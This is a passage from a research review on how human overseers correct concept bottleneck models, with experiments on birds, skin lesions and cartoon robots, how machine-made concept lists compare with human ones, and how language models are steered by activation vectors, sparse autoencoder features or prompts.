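This halves the pull at *p* = 0.5, from 0.5 to 0.25. At *p* = 0.1, where the model's prediction strongly contradicts the label, the pull falls only from 0.9 to 0.81.

Penaloza and colleagues proved that wrong labels distort each training step less under this method than under ordinary training. The theorem is limited because it compares the absolute size of the distortion, and the method also shrinks the effect of correct labels. Halving every step of ordinary training would reduce the distortion too. The experiments are better evidence. With 10% to 40% of concept labels flipped, models trained this way generally lost less accuracy and continued to benefit from corrections, except at the highest rates.

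They also tried a more realistic pattern of mistakes, based on how confident CUB's original annotators had been. The program flipped 10% of the labels with the highest confidence rating, 20% of those with the next, and so on up to 40%. Accuracy fell from 75.3% to 73.3% for the ordinary model and from 80.0% to 79.3% for the one trained with preference optimization. Both models were jointly trained, which probably protected their answers, but their concept predictions declined more. A common measure of how well a model ranks cases with a concept above cases without it, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, fell from 0.94 to 0.88 for the ordinary model and from 0.95 to 0.91 for the other.

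### Replaying people's real uncertainty

All of these simulated overseers gave definite answers. In 2023, Collins and colleagues tested the effect of giving a model real people's uncertainty as input. Their experiments mostly used a concept embedding model, a variant that represents each concept by a list of numbers as well as a probability.

The researchers began with the confidence ratings that CUB's annotators had given. When an annotator had marked an answer "Probably", the researchers tried entering different probabilities for it, and this choice alone could change species accuracy dramatically. Annotators' answers also became much less useful when the researchers spread the uncertainty across every beak shape instead of only the most likely ones. On chest x-rays, entering "uncertain" findings as absent made corrections less effective than entering any probability above zero, because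 the model could no longer distinguish a doubtful finding from a clear negative.

Some of the loss from an unsure overseer therefore comes from how their uncertainty is recorded, and a better form could avoid it. Collins and colleagues built a form that showed an image and a group of options, such as wing colours. People selected the plausible options and dragged a bar to give each a probability. The researchers recruited 89 crowd workers, each of whom described two birds on all 28 groups of concepts. The dataset, CUB-S, has 4,984 graded annotations. About half the images were ones that several trained models had misclassified, so the birds were harder than usual.

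Most workers were reasonably well calibrated, judged against the average of the original annotations for each species. That comparison overstates their calibration, because they correctly gave zero to many rare options, such as purple. A few were very poorly calibrated. On average, workers gave too little probability to unlikely options and too much to likely ones. Many rounded to 0 or 100, and others left the bar at its default of 50. Some of the apparent errors were details that the new workers noticed and the original annotators had missed, so the original annotations are an imperfect standard.

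The researchers then entered these answers into models as corrections. The workers never saw a model's predictions, so the experiment tests how good their answers were but not whether they could spot a model's mistake. Some answers changed a model's prediction from the wrong species to the right one, and others did the reverse. When the program picked concepts at random, the models made poor use of the answers. It did better with a policy called Skyline, which tries every remaining concept and picks the one whose human answer most increases the probability of the correct species. Nobody could use Skyline in practice, because it requires both the correct species and the person's answer beforehand. But its results show that the crowd's answers contained useful information for a program that could select which ones to use.

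Training on graded labels made models more robust to graded answers, though not completely. In a test with handwritten digits, some uncertainty in the training labels helped, but too much made the models worse. Collins and colleagues called for models that learn when to trust a person. Two later attempts at this are the deferring models of Pugnana and colleagues and the latent class model's allowance for errors, although the latent class model was tested only with yes-or-no answers.

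### Choosing which concept to ask about

An overseer rarely has time to check 112 concepts, so researchers have devised policies for choosing which one to ask about next. Park and colleagues compared six. One picks at random, and the simplest of the others picks the concept with the most uncertain prediction. Another picks the concept that contributes most to the current answer. Two more consider both replies the overseer could give; one estimates how much each reply would change the final answer, and the other estimates how much more certain the answer would become. The sixth picks the concept whose prediction has the largest error, which works only in simulation because it requires knowing the true values.

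Choosing questions well saves a lot of effort if the answers are right. For a cleanly trained model on CUB, ten corrections raised accuracy from 74.3% to 76.8% when chosen at random and to 87.0% when chosen by uncertainty. The best way to choose questions varies by dataset, however. *Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models* reports tests of the stochastic model in which five questions chosen by uncertainty led to 87.9% accuracy on CUB, compared with 84.4% for questions chosen to reveal most about the final answer. On CIFAR-10, choosing by uncertainty led to only 71.4%, compared with 78.7% for the other method.

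Shen, Hsu and colleagues (2025) designed the method in *Adaptive Test-Time Intervention for Concept Bottleneck Models* for less experienced users. They observed that people often have to correct models under pressure and without full knowledge of the subject. Their method replaces *f* with a set of small decision trees that imitate it. Each path through a tree combines at most three concepts, and the program asks first about the path whose contribution differs most between the possible answers. On birds photographed against unfamiliar backgrounds, seven of these small groups of questions achieved as much as thirty did with the original *f*. Some of the gain may come from simpler corrections, because the trees take a yes or no where the original *f* needs a numerical score.

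The method also works on text. In one restaurant review, a customer praised everything except the loud music, and the model predicted five stars instead of four. It had relied on the concept "Customer Expectations", which the review didn't mention. The trees put this concept in the first group to check, and correcting that group fixed the rating.

However, these tests don't show that the method works for people who know less. The program entered true values for the birds. Shen and colleagues used labels from three PhD students in statistics or computer science for the texts. Labeling restaurant reviews requires no special knowledge, so those labels were probably good.

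*Learning to Intervene on Concept Bottlenecks* (Steinmann, Stammer and colleagues, 2024) describes a system that needs fewer corrections because it reuses earlier ones. The system stores an internal summary of each case the model got wrong, together with the correction, and automatically applies that correction to new cases that are similar enough. It can also flag cases that resemble past mistakes for a person to check. Reusing corrections raised accuracy on bird photographs from 64.8% to 69.1%. On the cases that matched a stored mistake, accuracy rose from 5.0% to 88.7%. But Steinmann and colleagues assumed that people give correct values. If an overseer wrongly removed "streaks" from one mole, the system could repeat her mistake on every mole that looks similar, so reusing corrections may require more skill for each answer, even though it requires fewer answers.

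Choosing which concepts to ask about can lower the skill an overseer needs, depending on why the model is uncertain. Asking about uncertain concepts lowers the break-even accuracy, but if the model is unsure because a branch hides the tail in the image, a person will be unsure too. Policies that select influential concepts add another risk, because wrong answers about those concepts do the most harm.

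A policy also needs to account for what the overseer knows. Suppose a model is right 50% of the time about streaks and 70% of the time about whether a mole has more than one colour. A lay overseer might be right 55% of the time about streaks and 95% about colours. A policy that selects the most uncertain concept would have her label streaks, which would raise that concept's accuracy by five percentage points, whereas labelling colours would raise accuracy on colours by 25 points.

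### How real ignorance differs from random mistakes

People who don't know a subject make mistakes that follow a pattern. In the earlier example of two species that differ on 20 of CUB's 112 concepts, random mistakes almost never made one look more like the other. But an overseer who mistakes the first species for the second and fills in the concepts from memory could get those 20 wrong and the other 92 right. She would be 82% accurate, slightly better than the simulated overseer, yet her answers would match the wrong species every time. The latent class model's check against typical combinations would help little, because her answers would be fully consistent with one another.

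Random flips also misrepresent how non-experts handle unfamiliar terms. Flipping labels makes rare concepts look common, but the crowd workers in CUB-S seldom chose "buff", a yellowish brown, even when it was appropriate. A lay labeller who doesn't know a term may never use it, which leaves the model with almost no examples to learn it from. Adding labellers would not solve this, because few of them are likely to know the term either.

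Park and colleagues made the simulated mistakes more realistic by confining them to related concepts, such as different wing colours. The decline was broadly similar, with slightly greater losses in concept accuracy when many labels were wrong. But the program still chose the wrong colours at random, whereas a person who confuses rufous with red will do so on every rufous bird. The robot experiment by Skirzyński and colleagues also showed that a single error rate does not describe what someone knows. To simulate a novice, researchers would need to know her error rate on each concept, which terms she confuses, and when the same thing misleads both her and the model. They can learn this only by watching people do the task.

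## Concept lists from experts, annotators and machines compared

An overseer can correct only the concepts on a model's list. If the list omits a feature that matters, or if the model uses a concept in a way that doesn't match its name, even perfect corrections may not help. Whoever chooses and labels the concepts therefore limits what any later overseer can achieve. Expert labour is expensive, so many developers now get the list from a language model and the labels from a model that matches text to images.

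Comparing such lists on real data is hard because nobody knows exactly which concepts separate malignant moles from benign ones. Skirzyński and colleagues avoided this problem by using their cartoon robots, whose type depends on a rule the researchers wrote.

### Robots with a known rule

Every robot is either a Glorp or a Drent, and its type depends on a score:

score = 6*n* + 8*p* − 3*k* − 2*b* − 16.5

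Here *n* counts how many of five features the robot has: a closed mouth, a round body, a round head, antennae and triangular ears. The other letters equal 1 if the robot has pointy feet (*p*), knees (*k*) or elbows (*b*), and 0 if it doesn't. Robots with a positive score are usually Glorps and those with a negative score are usually Drents. Chance affects the label only when the score is near zero, so someone who knew every feature would be right 99% of the time.

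The model has less information. It receives images 32 pixels wide, and its knee detector does no better than chance on them. Elbows affect the type but are not among the concepts, so nobody can correct the model about them. The training images show only six of the ten foot shapes, while the test images show all ten equally often.

The researchers trained models on five concept lists:

- The true list has seven concepts from the rule, and describes feet only as pointy or flat.
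- The annotator list has the twelve concepts that people would plausibly write down after looking at the training images. It replaces "pointy or flat" with the six foot shapes in those images. The researchers built it themselves, without real annotators.
- The machine-labelled list has the same twelve concepts, but the labels come from CLIP, a model that scores how well a piece of text matches an image.
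- The machine-written list has twelve concepts proposed by the language model Gemini 2.5 Pro.
- The word list has twelve single words that CLIP ranked highest.

Three simulated overseers then corrected the models. The first always entered the true value. The second, the "expert", was right 80% of the time on every concept. The third was a smaller language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, which answered questions about a larger image of each robot. A program selected robots for correction when the answers had more than a 20% chance of changing the predicted type. The table shows the share of robots that a plain concept bottleneck model identified correctly before any corrections and after each overseer corrected every concept on the selected robots.

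| Concept list | No corrections | Perfect overseer | 80%-accurate expert | Language model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True | 84.5% | 92.0% | 86.0% | 83.6% |
| Annotator | 77.6% | 85.7% | 80.5% | 80.3% |
| Machine-labelled | 71.9% | 53.6% | 52.3% | 53.3% |
| Machine-written | 72.7% | 64.1% | 55.4% | 41.1% |
| Single words | 74.2% | 68.4% | 58.7% | 49.9% |

A "black box", an ordinary neural network with no concepts, was right about 88% of the time. With perfect corrections, the plain model was more accurate than the black box on the true list but not on the annotator list. On the three machine-made lists, every overseer made the model worse. Half of all robots are Glorps, so guessing would be right about half the time, and the model with machine-labelled concepts ended up close to that.

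On the true list, one perfect correction per robot was enough to reach 91.8%. The expert did better by stopping after one correction (88.6%) than by correcting everything (86.0%). Based on the break-even rule, this is probably because the model judged most of the other concepts more accurately than the expert did.

### When a broad concept beats a finer one

The annotator list records the exact shape of a robot's foot. This detail makes it look more informative than the true list, but it is weak on the 40% of test robots whose foot shape was missing from the training images.

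Take a robot with antennae and a round head but none of the other three features, and no knees or elbows. With pointy feet it scores 12 + 8 − 16.5 = 3.5, which makes it a Glorp. With flat feet it scores −4.5, which makes it a Drent. If the foot has an unfamiliar shape, the correct answer to all six foot questions on the annotator list is "no", whether the foot is pointy or flat. The model therefore receives the same values for both robots and has to give the same answer. An overseer can see that the foot is pointy, but the list has no question that lets them record it.

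After perfect corrections, the model with the annotator list identified 77% of the robots with unfamiliar feet, and the model with the true list identified 91%. For robots with familiar feet, the figures were 92% and 93%.

This is good evidence that a rough concept can work better than a detailed one. That should also hold outside the experiment, because a person who knows only "pointy" and "flat" can apply them to a foot nobody has catalogued. But the rough concept had an advantage here, because the researchers took it from the rule. Choosing the right level of detail takes some knowledge of what drives the answer, and in medicine only an expert may know that.

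Skirzyński and colleagues tested three more elaborate designs that pass extra information from the image alongside the concepts. Even with perfect corrections, none beat the ordinary network on the annotator list. One of them, the concept embedding model, did contain the missing information in its internal values, but in a form that the rest of the model had never learned to use. A simple classifier trained on those values for robots with unfamiliar feet could tell pointy from flat with 99% accuracy, but one trained on familiar feet was only 30% to 90% accurate on the unfamiliar ones.

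### Why true values can make a model worse

The results for the machine-made lists are stranger, because the perfect overseer entered only correct values. Leakage explains them. *f* had learned to use extra information in the model's graded scores, and replacing those scores with a correct "yes" or "no" removed it.

To test this explanation, Skirzyński and colleagues repeated the corrections with the model's own answers, rounded to yes or no. If the model gave "antennae" a probability of 0.7, the program entered "yes"; if it gave 0.3, "no". This discarded the exact probabilities but kept the model's yes-or-no answer for each concept, so it should have made no difference if wrong concept values were the problem.

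On the machine-labelled list, replacing the model's graded scores with its own rounded answers lowered accuracy on the corrected robots by 11.3 percentage points, compared with 14.7 points for the true values. Both lowered it by 7.8 points on the machine-written list and by 5.2 on the word list. Most or all of the damage on these three lists therefore came from replacing the graded scores, whatever the overseer put in their place. On the true list, rounding changed nothing for the plain model, whose *f* had learned from definite yes-or-no values, and true values raised accuracy on the corrected robots by 25.4 points.

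More domain expertise can't fix a model like this, since the perfect overseer already had complete knowledge. An overseer would need model expertise to recognise that the concepts were unsafe to edit. The lowest figure in the table, 41.1%, is for the combination that needs the least human work, in which one language model writes the concepts and another corrects them.

The problem also appeared when one type was rare, as melanoma is among moles. Under a second rule that made 87.5% of robots Glorps, the plain model with any of the machine-made lists scored 87.5% before corrections, the same as calling every robot a Glorp. Perfect corrections lowered accuracy to between 57.6% and 72.1% on these lists, but raised it from 83.9% to 97.3% on the true list and from 80.8% to 94.1% on the annotator list. An imperfect list written and labelled as people would do it was therefore still far safer to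 correct than a machine-made one.

### Knowing the one concept that matters

The simulated expert achieved 42% of the gain from perfect corrections, while the language model achieved 11% with about the same average accuracy. The gap arose because the language model was right about knees only 50% of the time. Knees have little weight in the rule, but they decide close cases. A robot with three of the five main features, flat feet and no elbows scores 1.5 without knees and −1.5 with them. To average 80% over seven concepts, the language model must have been right about 85% of the time on the other six. That is better than the expert, but the image model needed less help with those concepts.

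When the researchers swapped the expert's and the language model's answers about knees, with at most one correction per robot on the true list, accuracy fell from 88.6% to 84.0% with the expert as overseer and rose from 83.9% to 88.5% with the language model. Swapping their answers on any other concept changed accuracy by at most 1.2 points.

This is somewhat encouraging for non-experts. Someone who could recognise knees but knew nothing else about robots could probably have supplied most of the benefit, though somebody would first have had to find out that the model handled knees poorly.

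Professional judgement can also remove the benefit of intervening before an overseer is involved. Developers sometimes restrict how a model may use a concept, for example by requiring that a symptom never lower the predicted risk of a disease. Skirzyński and colleagues used a restriction that a practitioner might choose to make their model ignore knees. They did not allow the model to count knees as evidence against a robot being a Glorp. Because the true weight is negative, training set it to zero.

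This decision was sensible by the usual checks. Accuracy in training fell only from 93.0% to 91.5%, and accuracy on new robots before corrections rose because the model had stopped relying on a guess. But corrections then brought only a small part of their usual gain. The practitioner had misunderstood the model more than the robots. A concept that a model can't detect is useless while the model works alone, but it may be the most valuable one to keep if a person is going to fill it in.

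### Skin lesions and birds

Robots are a simplified case, so the researchers repeated the comparison on two real datasets. Derm7pt contains dermoscopy images with seven concepts labelled by clinicians. For CUB, they used the first 25 species and the crowd workers' original labels, without the majority vote that most studies apply. On each dataset, they trained one model on the human labels and another on labels from CLIP. A program then corrected both models' concept predictions using the recorded human values.

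| Dataset and source of training labels | No corrections | Up to one concept corrected | All concepts corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Derm7pt, clinicians | 69.0% | 72.5% | 83.8% |
| Derm7pt, CLIP | 69.7% | 62.4% | 68.8% |
| CUB, crowd workers | 39.6% | 43.6% | 70.6% |
| CUB, CLIP | 84.8% | 83.6% | 44.5% |

On the skin lesions, the model trained on the clinicians' labels had no advantage before correction but was 15 points ahead after full correction. A team that compared only the two models' initial accuracy would have had no reason to pay the clinicians. The program made the corrections in place of a dermatologist, so the result doesn't show how real dermatologists would have done.

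On the bird photographs, the model trained on CLIP's labels was more accurate with no corrections than the model trained on human labels was with every correction. This is a poor test of expert labelling, because each human label was the noisy opinion of one lay worker, and the labels covered 312 attributes but only about 1,400 photographs. The result also comes from a single training run. Still, if nobody intends to correct the model, machine labels may be both better and cheaper.

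### The case for automated lists

The design that did so badly under correction had been an advance in scale. In *Label-Free Concept Bottleneck Models*, Oikarinen, Das and colleagues (2023) built a concept bottleneck model without any human labels. They asked the language model GPT-3 for each category's most important features, the things commonly seen around it, and the broader groups it belongs to. A program then deleted phrases that were too long, too close to the name of a category, nearly identical to another phrase, or absent from the training images. The model learned to imitate CLIP's scores for the remaining concepts, and a final layer used about 25 to 35 of them to predict each category.

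On CUB, the label-free model correctly identified 74.3% of the birds using 211 generated concepts, compared with 59.6% for an earlier design that used CUB's own concept list and 76.7% for an ordinary network. The label-free model was also the first of its kind to work on ImageNet, a collection of more than a million photographs in 1,000 categories. It used 4,505 concepts there, which would have been too expensive for experts to label on every photograph, and reached 72.0%.

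Oikarinen and colleagues warned that an automatically generated list may miss important concepts for lack of domain knowledge, and suggested producing it with a human expert. For medical and other specialist datasets that already have concept labels, they recommended methods that use those labels.

They also edited their ImageNet model by hand. The model had misclassified a photograph of a strainer as a poke bonnet because it scored "a hat" highly, and setting that score to zero corrected the prediction. Other edits applied to every image. To stop the model from classifying grasshoppers as crickets, they strengthened the link between "a green color" and grasshoppers and weakened its link to crickets. Five edits of this kind corrected 38 predictions and introduced 17 errors, which raised overall accuracy from 71.98% to 72.02%. Accuracy on the ten categories involved rose by 4.2 points.

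Such edits demand little domain expertise, since anyone might know that grasshoppers are green, but a fair amount of model expertise. The harder part was finding a concept that would fix the mistake without disturbing other categories, and deciding how far to change its weight, which the researchers recommended checking against a separate set of images. The five edits were the ones that turned out well in a quick exploration, so they don't show what an average edit would do.

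Later work suggests that a concept list doesn't have to be tailored to the task. In *CLIP-Free, Label Free, Unsupervised Concept Bottleneck Models*, Sammani, Fischer and Deligiannis (2025) compared concepts that language models had generated for ImageNet with a general list, by default the 20,000 most common English words minus those that gave away the category. The four image models they tested were 2.3 to 2.9 points more accurate with the general list. Earlier researchers had found the same and attributed it to false associations in the generated lists.

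General words cause errors of their own. The model linked "drake", a male duck, to "Rihanna" and "lyric" because Drake is also a musician, and it linked the African grey parrot to "Tanzania" and "purple". These associations contributed only about 0.01% of the prediction score, but an overseer who saw them would reasonably suspect other errors.

The choice between machine-made lists can matter very little. In *Caption Bottleneck Models*, Cagliyan, Ozdemir and colleagues (2026) replaced an existing concept model's list, written by a language model, with phrases they extracted from descriptions of the actual images. With about five concepts counting towards each answer, accuracy rose by less than half a point on each of three datasets.

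### High accuracy from poor concepts

These comparisons measure accuracy before anyone corrects anything, and a model can score well on that with concepts that mean almost nothing. Shi, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Multimodal Concept Bottleneck Models*, explain how. An ordinary classifier multiplies the features of an image, φ(*x*), by a table of weights *W*. A concept model with a linear *f* does it in two steps, first computing concepts with one table, *W*<sub>C</sub>, and then answers with another, *W*<sub>F</sub>:

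*W*<sub>F</sub> *W*<sub>C</sub> φ(*x*).

If there are enough concepts, training can find a *W*<sub>F</sub> that makes the product *W*<sub>F</sub>*W*<sub>C</sub> nearly equal to *W*, even if *W*<sub>C</sub> consists of random numbers. The named concepts then place no real restriction on the model. This may partly explain why 20,000 everyday words did so well. Limiting each category to a few concepts, as the label-free design does, makes such a *W*<sub>F</sub> harder to find.

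Shi and colleagues removed the separately trained *f*. Their model turns the image and each category's name into profiles of concepts, then picks the category whose profile best matches the image's. With five concepts used for each answer, it averaged 71.1% on four benchmarks, 2.5 points more than the best earlier model.

The labels remain a weak point because an object detector searched each training image only for the concepts generated for that image's correct category. If "black wings" were on the crow's list but not on the blackbird's, every training photograph of a blackbird would be labeled as having no black wings. An overseer who went by what she could see would then use the concept differently from the model.

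Debole, Passerini and colleagues (2025), in *If Concept Bottlenecks Are the Question, Are Foundation Models the Answer?*, separated label quality from the choice of list by giving every model the same human-chosen concepts and varying only who labelled them. The quality of the machine labels depended heavily on the subject. On CUB, the object detector Grounding DINO agreed closely with the human labels, with a precision of 0.97 and a recall of 0.90, where 1 is perfect. CLIP scored 0.53 and 0.58. On computer-generated pictures of coloured shapes, which are easy for people to label, no machine had a precision above 0.32. The researchers suspect that such images differ too much from the photographs these systems learned from. The same may be true of cartoon robots, which would make the robot results look worse than results on ordinary photographs.

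Poor labels often had little effect on the final answers. On CUB, the label-free model scored 0.68 for its answers and 0.25 for the accuracy of its concepts, while the model with human labels scored 0.69 and 0.91. On the coloured shapes, the label-free model scored 0.96 for answers and 0.31 for concepts, while the model with human labels scored 0.99 for both.

Debole and colleagues also measured leakage, meaning how much better a model's concept values predicted the answer than the true values did. On a scale from 0 to 1, the label-free model scored 0.64 on the shapes and 0.53 on photographs of celebrities, compared with 0.18 and 0.41 for the model with human labels. Human labelling reduced leakage in these cases but didn't prevent it.

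On CUB the order was reversed, with 0.01 for the label-free model and 0.10 for the other. The label-free model scored this low even though it collapsed on CUB under full correction. The measure registers leakage only if the model's concepts predict the answer better than the true ones do. After CUB's usual majority vote, the true values almost identify the species by themselves, so the model's concepts have little room to do better. A model with a low leakage score can therefore still be unsafe to correct.

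### Why some edits help and others do harm

Several studies nonetheless report that editing machine-made concepts improves a model. Sammani and colleagues had five versions of their model sort 140 photographs into water birds and land birds, a task on which models tend to rely on the background instead of the bird. The versions scored between 52.9% and 54.3%, little better than chance. The researchers then cut by 90% the strength of every concept that didn't describe a bird, and accuracy rose by 4 to 6 points but stayed below 60%. This edit was coarse and required only the ability to tell words about birds from words about scenery.

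Cagliyan and colleagues report larger gains. In their system, one model describes an image in several captions, a program removes any category names, and a second model predicts the category from the captions. The intervention was a program that added one descriptive phrase to each caption. It raised accuracy on the twenty most often confused categories in each dataset, from 41.7% to 55.5% for birds, from 60.6% to 72.8% for flowers and from 62.3% to 75.2% for a set of everyday objects and animals.

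To choose each phrase, the program looked up the correct category and took the phrase most closely associated with it. For a misidentified crow, it would add the phrase that best indicates a crow, whether or not the photograph showed that feature. An overseer could do the same only if she already recognised the bird, and then she wouldn't need the model. The test shows that the model responds to edits, but not that a person with partial knowledge would choose helpful ones. A phrase typical of the wrong species would probably lead the model to a wrong answer just as effectively.

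The kind of edit also matters. Adding a phrase to a caption leaves the rest of the description intact, and the second model doesn't receive the image, so there are no graded scores to overwrite. Reducing the scenery concepts to a tenth leaves the bird concepts unchanged. Even the edit to "a hat" was mild, because Oikarinen and colleagues had scaled the scores so that each concept averaged zero. In the robot experiment, the program pushed scores on the machine-made lists to the 5th or 95th percentile of their usual range. This is a natural way to express "definitely not" or "definitely", but it overwrites any other information in the score. A developer who expects non-experts to correct such a model could reduce the risk by offering them gentler edits, and could run the test with rounded answers beforehand, since it requires no expert or concept labels.

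Feng, Kothari and colleagues (2024), in *Bayesian Concept Bottleneck Models with LLM Priors*, tried to get usable concepts from a language model by checking its suggestions against data. Their concepts are typically questions with a yes-or-no answer, such as whether a patient currently has diabetes, so an overseer's "no" means the same to the model as its own. The model uses only about five at a time. In each round, the method removes one concept, and the language model suggests replacements after seeing part of the data. The rest of the data then decides. In the basic version, the method accepts a new concept with probability

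min(1, *L*<sub>new</sub> / *L*<sub>old</sub>),

where *L* is the likelihood of the remaining answers under each list. A concept that makes those answers more likely always gets in, and one that makes them half as likely gets in half the time. The researchers proved that with enough data, and under certain technical conditions, the method settles on the most predictive concepts even if the language model's suggestions are poor. When they used it to help a hospital's data science team revise a prediction model, clinicians found the result much easier to interpret and act on.

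The data can also help set the level of detail. "Smoking status" could become the narrower "has quit smoking" or the broader "substance use", and the method can try each. For the robots, a limit of about five concepts would favour "pointy feet" over six separate shapes. But data with only six kinds of foot could not show whether the broader concept also holds for the other four kinds.

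## Steering language models from a short description of a concept

An overseer can steer a language model by describing a concept in a sentence or two, without a concept list or labelled examples. Another language model turns the description into training material, and a program uses that material to work out how to change the first model's internal activations. This works well for many broad concepts, such as a mood or a personality trait, but badly for exact requests, such as using a particular word. However, putting the same description in the prompt usually works at least as well and requires no knowledge of the model's internals.

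### From a description to a vector

Earlier methods often relied on hand-written prompts. In *Persona Vectors* (2025), Chen, Arditi and colleagues at Anthropic automated the process, starting from the name and description of a character trait. Robertson, Zhu and colleagues used the same method for 20 concepts in *When Is Rank-1 Steering Cheap?* (2026). One was "culinary-centric", which they defined as a habit of framing answers in terms of cooking, such as calling a workflow a recipe and data its ingredients.

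From this definition, the language model GPT-5 wrote 100 questions and five pairs of opposing instructions. One instruction in a pair might tell the model to explain everything through cooking, and the other to avoid mentioning food. The model to be steered then answered every question under both instructions of every pair, which gave 500 pairs of answers. A program recorded the model's activations, the long lists of numbers that represent the text at each layer of the network, and averaged them over each answer. If *h*⁺ is the average for the cooking answer and *h*⁻ the average for its opposite, the steering vector is the mean difference over all *N* pairs:

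*v* = (1/*N*) Σ (*h*⁺ − *h*⁻).

To steer the model, the program adds a multiple of this vector, α*v*, to the activations *h* at one layer while the model answers a new question. The number α sets the strength, and a negative α suppresses the concept.

An example with only two numbers per activation shows why this works. On a question about computer files, the activations average (3, 5) for the cooking answer and (3, 1) for its opposite, a difference of (0, 4). On a question about taxes, the averages are (7, 4) and (6, 2), a difference of (1, 2). Subtraction removes most of what concerns files or taxes, and the mean difference, (0.5, 3), is the steering vector. If the activation on a question about the weather is (2, 1), steering with α = 1 changes it to (2.5, 4), and the model may bring cooking into its answer. The 0.5 may have nothing to do with cooking, but the program adds it too, which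 is one way side effects arise.

### Choosing a labelled feature

Instead of having a vector made to order, an overseer can choose one from a catalogue. The catalogue comes from a sparse autoencoder, a second network that learns to rewrite each activation *x* as a combination of a few "features" out of many thousands. One half of it calculates how active each feature is, and the other half rebuilds the activation from those values:

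*z* = σ(*xW*<sub>enc</sub> + *b*<sub>enc</sub>),  x̂ = *zW*<sub>dec</sub> + *b*<sub>dec</sub>.

Here σ sets weak values to zero, and training penalises the error in x̂ and the number of active features. Each feature's row in *W*<sub>dec</sub> serves as its steering vector.

Nobody decides beforehand what the features will represent, so a language model usually labels them afterwards by reading the passages in which each one is most active. An overseer who wants the model to write more about cooking only has to search the labels for "cooking", but the result depends on whether the label is right.

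### Steering compared with prompting

In *AxBench*, Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025) compared both routes with ordinary prompting on 500 concepts taken from the labels of sparse autoencoder features. For each concept, they assembled 144 training examples, half of which contained it. A language model wrote the positive examples, and the training data for one concept cost less than a cent. They steered the 2-billion and 9-billion-parameter versions of Google's Gemma 2. For the prompting test, a language model turned the concept's label into an instruction, which the researchers put before each question.

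Another language model then rated every answer 0, 1 or 2 on how well it included the concept (*c*), followed the instruction (*i*) and read as fluent English (*f*). The overall score is the harmonic mean,

3 / (1/*c* + 1/*i* + 1/*f*),

which is zero if any of the ratings is zero. The researchers also tested how well each method could detect a concept in a text, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

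| Method | Detection | Steering (0 to 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction in the prompt | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| Retraining a small set of added weights (LoRA) | not tested | 0.615 |
| Vector trained for both detection and steering | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Mean-difference vector | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| Sparse autoencoder feature, chosen by label | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| Sparse autoencoder feature, chosen using the training examples | 0.917 | 0.157 |
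| Vector trained for detection only | 0.940 | 0.098 |

An average overall steering score of 0.239 means that at least three-quarters of the answers scored zero, because the lowest score above zero is 1. Scores for prompting rose with model size, from about 0.7 to about 1.07, while scores for the mean-difference vectors did not rise consistently.

Every method started from the same short label, so rough descriptions can't be the main reason vectors did worse than prompts. A language model could write a good instruction from the label, but averaging activations produced only a weak edit. The table also shows that a direction can be excellent for recognising a concept but nearly useless for producing it.

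Part of the problem with sparse autoencoders was their labels, which Wu and colleagues acknowledged tended to describe individual words and miss broader ideas. Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, tested whether better labels would help. They used tags that people had attached to their own posts on eleven Stack Exchange question-and-answer forums, on subjects from cooking to physics. A program measured how often each feature was active in each post and matched each feature with the tag that the feature predicted best. It then discarded rare tags and features with little effect on the model's output, and kept the 50 best matches.

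On the 9-billion-parameter Gemma, the tags from several forums scored about as high as LoRA, which had scored about 0.6 on that model in *AxBench*. They scored far higher than sparse autoencoders or mean-difference vectors had in earlier results, but still lower than prompting. Jørgensen and Hansen consider the comparison with prompting somewhat unfair, because developers train these models to follow instructions. They also describe feature steering as a controlled form of damage to the model, more useful for research than for products.

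The result is encouraging for rough specifications, since the forum users wrote their tags to sort posts, not to train anything. But the method started with features and looked for tags that fit them, whereas an overseer usually starts with a concept, and the catalogue may have no feature for it. Better names also accounted for only part of the improvement, because the features that the program selected steered better than randomly chosen ones even with their original machine-written labels.

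### Broad requests and exact ones

Xu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *How Controllable Are Large Language Models?*, directly tested how the level of detail in a request affects steering. Their benchmark, SteerEval, contains 72 concepts about personality, sentiment and language, divided equally among three levels of detail. For autonomy, the broadest request is to express the trait, the second is to express it through self-directed choices, and the third is to include the word "self-authored". Each concept has 70 training questions, each with one answer that fits the request and one that doesn't. A language model wrote the answers, and professional annotators reviewed them.

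The scoring resembles that of *AxBench* but runs from 0 to 4. The table shows the overall scores for personality on the 9-billion-parameter Gemma.

| Method | Broad trait | Manner of expression | Exact word |
|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 0.58 | 1.01 | 0.06 |
| Instruction in the prompt | 2.99 | 3.21 | 3.17 |
| Mean-difference vector | 3.10 | 3.10 | 0.05 |
| Vector trained on the paired answers | 3.04 | 3.48 | 2.12 |

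The steep drop for exact words appeared throughout the benchmark. Across three models and three domains, the mean-difference vector never scored above 0.39 at this level, while prompts without examples scored between 2.10 and 3.36. The vector's score changed much less from the first level to the second, and sometimes rose. Its control dropped sharply only when the request was for a particular string of characters, probably because one word has little influence on an average over a whole answer.

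These results also help explain the poor scores in *AxBench*. Many of its concepts were narrow, and Xu and colleagues suggest this is partly why prompting did so much better there. On broad concepts, vectors matched prompts and occasionally beat them.

None of this shows that a rough description works as well as an expert's. SteerEval's third-level requests are exact, but writing them doesn't take expertise. For example, anyone can ask a model to say "hooray". SteerEval has no requests like a dermatologist's definition of streaks, which is exact because it narrows the meaning of a word, not because it fixes the wording of an answer.

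Adding a few examples to a prompt often helped. For broad personality traits, three examples raised the score of an 8-billion-parameter Llama model from 2.46 to 3.25. More examples helped little more at the two broader levels, and for exact words they sometimes made the results worse, perhaps because the model copied accidental details. An overseer who finds a concept hard to define can therefore get much of the benefit from a few examples.

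*Beyond Steering* tested how well language models can write a passage with a requested degree of a concept, such as humor or persuasiveness. Simple prompts showed promise with one concept but did substantially worse when the request combined two.

### Why some concepts are harder to steer

When steering fails, an overseer may blame her description when a technical setting is at fault. Davarmanesh, Wilson and Radhakrishnan (2026) showed this in *Efficient and accurate steering of Large Language Models through attention-guided feature learning*. They steered models towards 512 concepts, including fears, moods and fields of expertise. Each concept began as a short instruction, such as to personify someone afraid of marriage. A program put this instruction before 200 of 400 general statements and compared the model's activations for those statements with its activations for the other 200.

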